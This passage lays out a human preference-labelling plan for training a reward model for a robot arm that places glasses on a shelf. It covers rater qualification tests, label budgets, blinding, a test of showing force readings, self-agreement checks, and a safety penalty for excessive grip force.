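The simulated users had stable preferences by design, and each group's labels were based on the same known qualities. Real raters might instead be grouped together because they all misread the same camera angle. Having raters write down their reasons would help show whether a group shares a value or is making the same mistake.

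### A labelling plan for one task

Suppose a developer has a robot arm that can place a drinking glass on a shelf most of the time, and now wants it to move well without squeezing too hard. The numbers below are a starting point for a small project, not an established standard.

The developer records each attempt with two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist, and also records the force in the gripper. Both attempts in a pair start with the glass in the same place. About two thirds of the pairs contain two successes, because these comparisons will matter most as the robot improves.

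Ten people take a qualification test after watching two of the best and two of the worst attempts. To pass, they must get at least 9 of 10 obvious pairs right, and at least 7 of 10 pairs with a small confirmed fault. Someone who guesses has about a 0.2% chance of passing. If all ten people are the kind of rater who is right on 95% of obvious pairs and 80% of subtle ones, about eight should pass.

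| Part of the plan | Pairs | Raters per pair | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring set | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| Training set | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Repeats from the training set | 200 | The same rater again | 200 |
| Total | | | 2,200 |

Each of the eight raters gives 275 labels. At a minute and a half per label, this takes about 55 hours across all eight, plus 5 hours for the qualification tests.

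Raters never see the name of the program that produced an attempt. Each rater sees the pairs in a different random order, with the two attempts randomly assigned to sides. For every attempt, they first record whether the glass ended up upright on the shelf and whether the robot hit or dropped anything, or answer "couldn't see". Then they choose the attempt with the better movement, or call a tie, and give a short reason. Two members of the developer's staff separately record how difficult each attempt was, using a list written in advance. For example, reaching between other glasses would count as harder than reaching over an empty shelf.

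Raters label the measuring set first, so that the developer can still change the instructions before they label the training set. In 40 of the measuring set's 100 pairs, the faster attempt exceeded the force limit. For each of these pairs, four randomly chosen raters see the force readings and the other four don't. If the readings reduce the share of choices for the faster attempt from 55% to 43%, the difference will be about twice its standard error, so the test can detect a large effect but not a small one. If the readings change people's choices, all raters should see them when labelling the training set.

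The developer also shouldn't let raters' preference for speed outweigh a dangerous grip. During training, any attempt that exceeds the force limit loses more points than the difference between the best and worst safe attempts, whatever the raters preferred.

A week after the main work, each rater judges 25 of their own training pairs again with the sides swapped. If raters agree with themselves on 82% of the 200 repeats, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, and the rate of careless errors is probably between 7% and 13%. The developer then compares this self-agreement with the agreement between raters on the 60 pairs in the measuring set that everyone saw under the same conditions. If raters also agree with each other about 82% of the time, that would suggest that careless errors explain most of the disagreement. If they agree only 70% of the time, the developer should read the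 written reasons and decide whether to favour one taste or train separate reward models.

With an error rate of 10%, the 1,200 training labels would be about as useful as 770 correct ones. Yang and colleagues trained simulated robots with between 200 and 2,000 labels, so this is a plausible number to start with, but a real robot may need more.

After training, the developer records 200 new attempts and compares their force readings with those from 200 attempts before training. If the robot exceeded the limit on 10% of attempts before training and 20% after, the increase would be almost three times its standard error. The developer should then stop using the reward model until new labels or a larger penalty have corrected it, even if raters prefer the new attempts.
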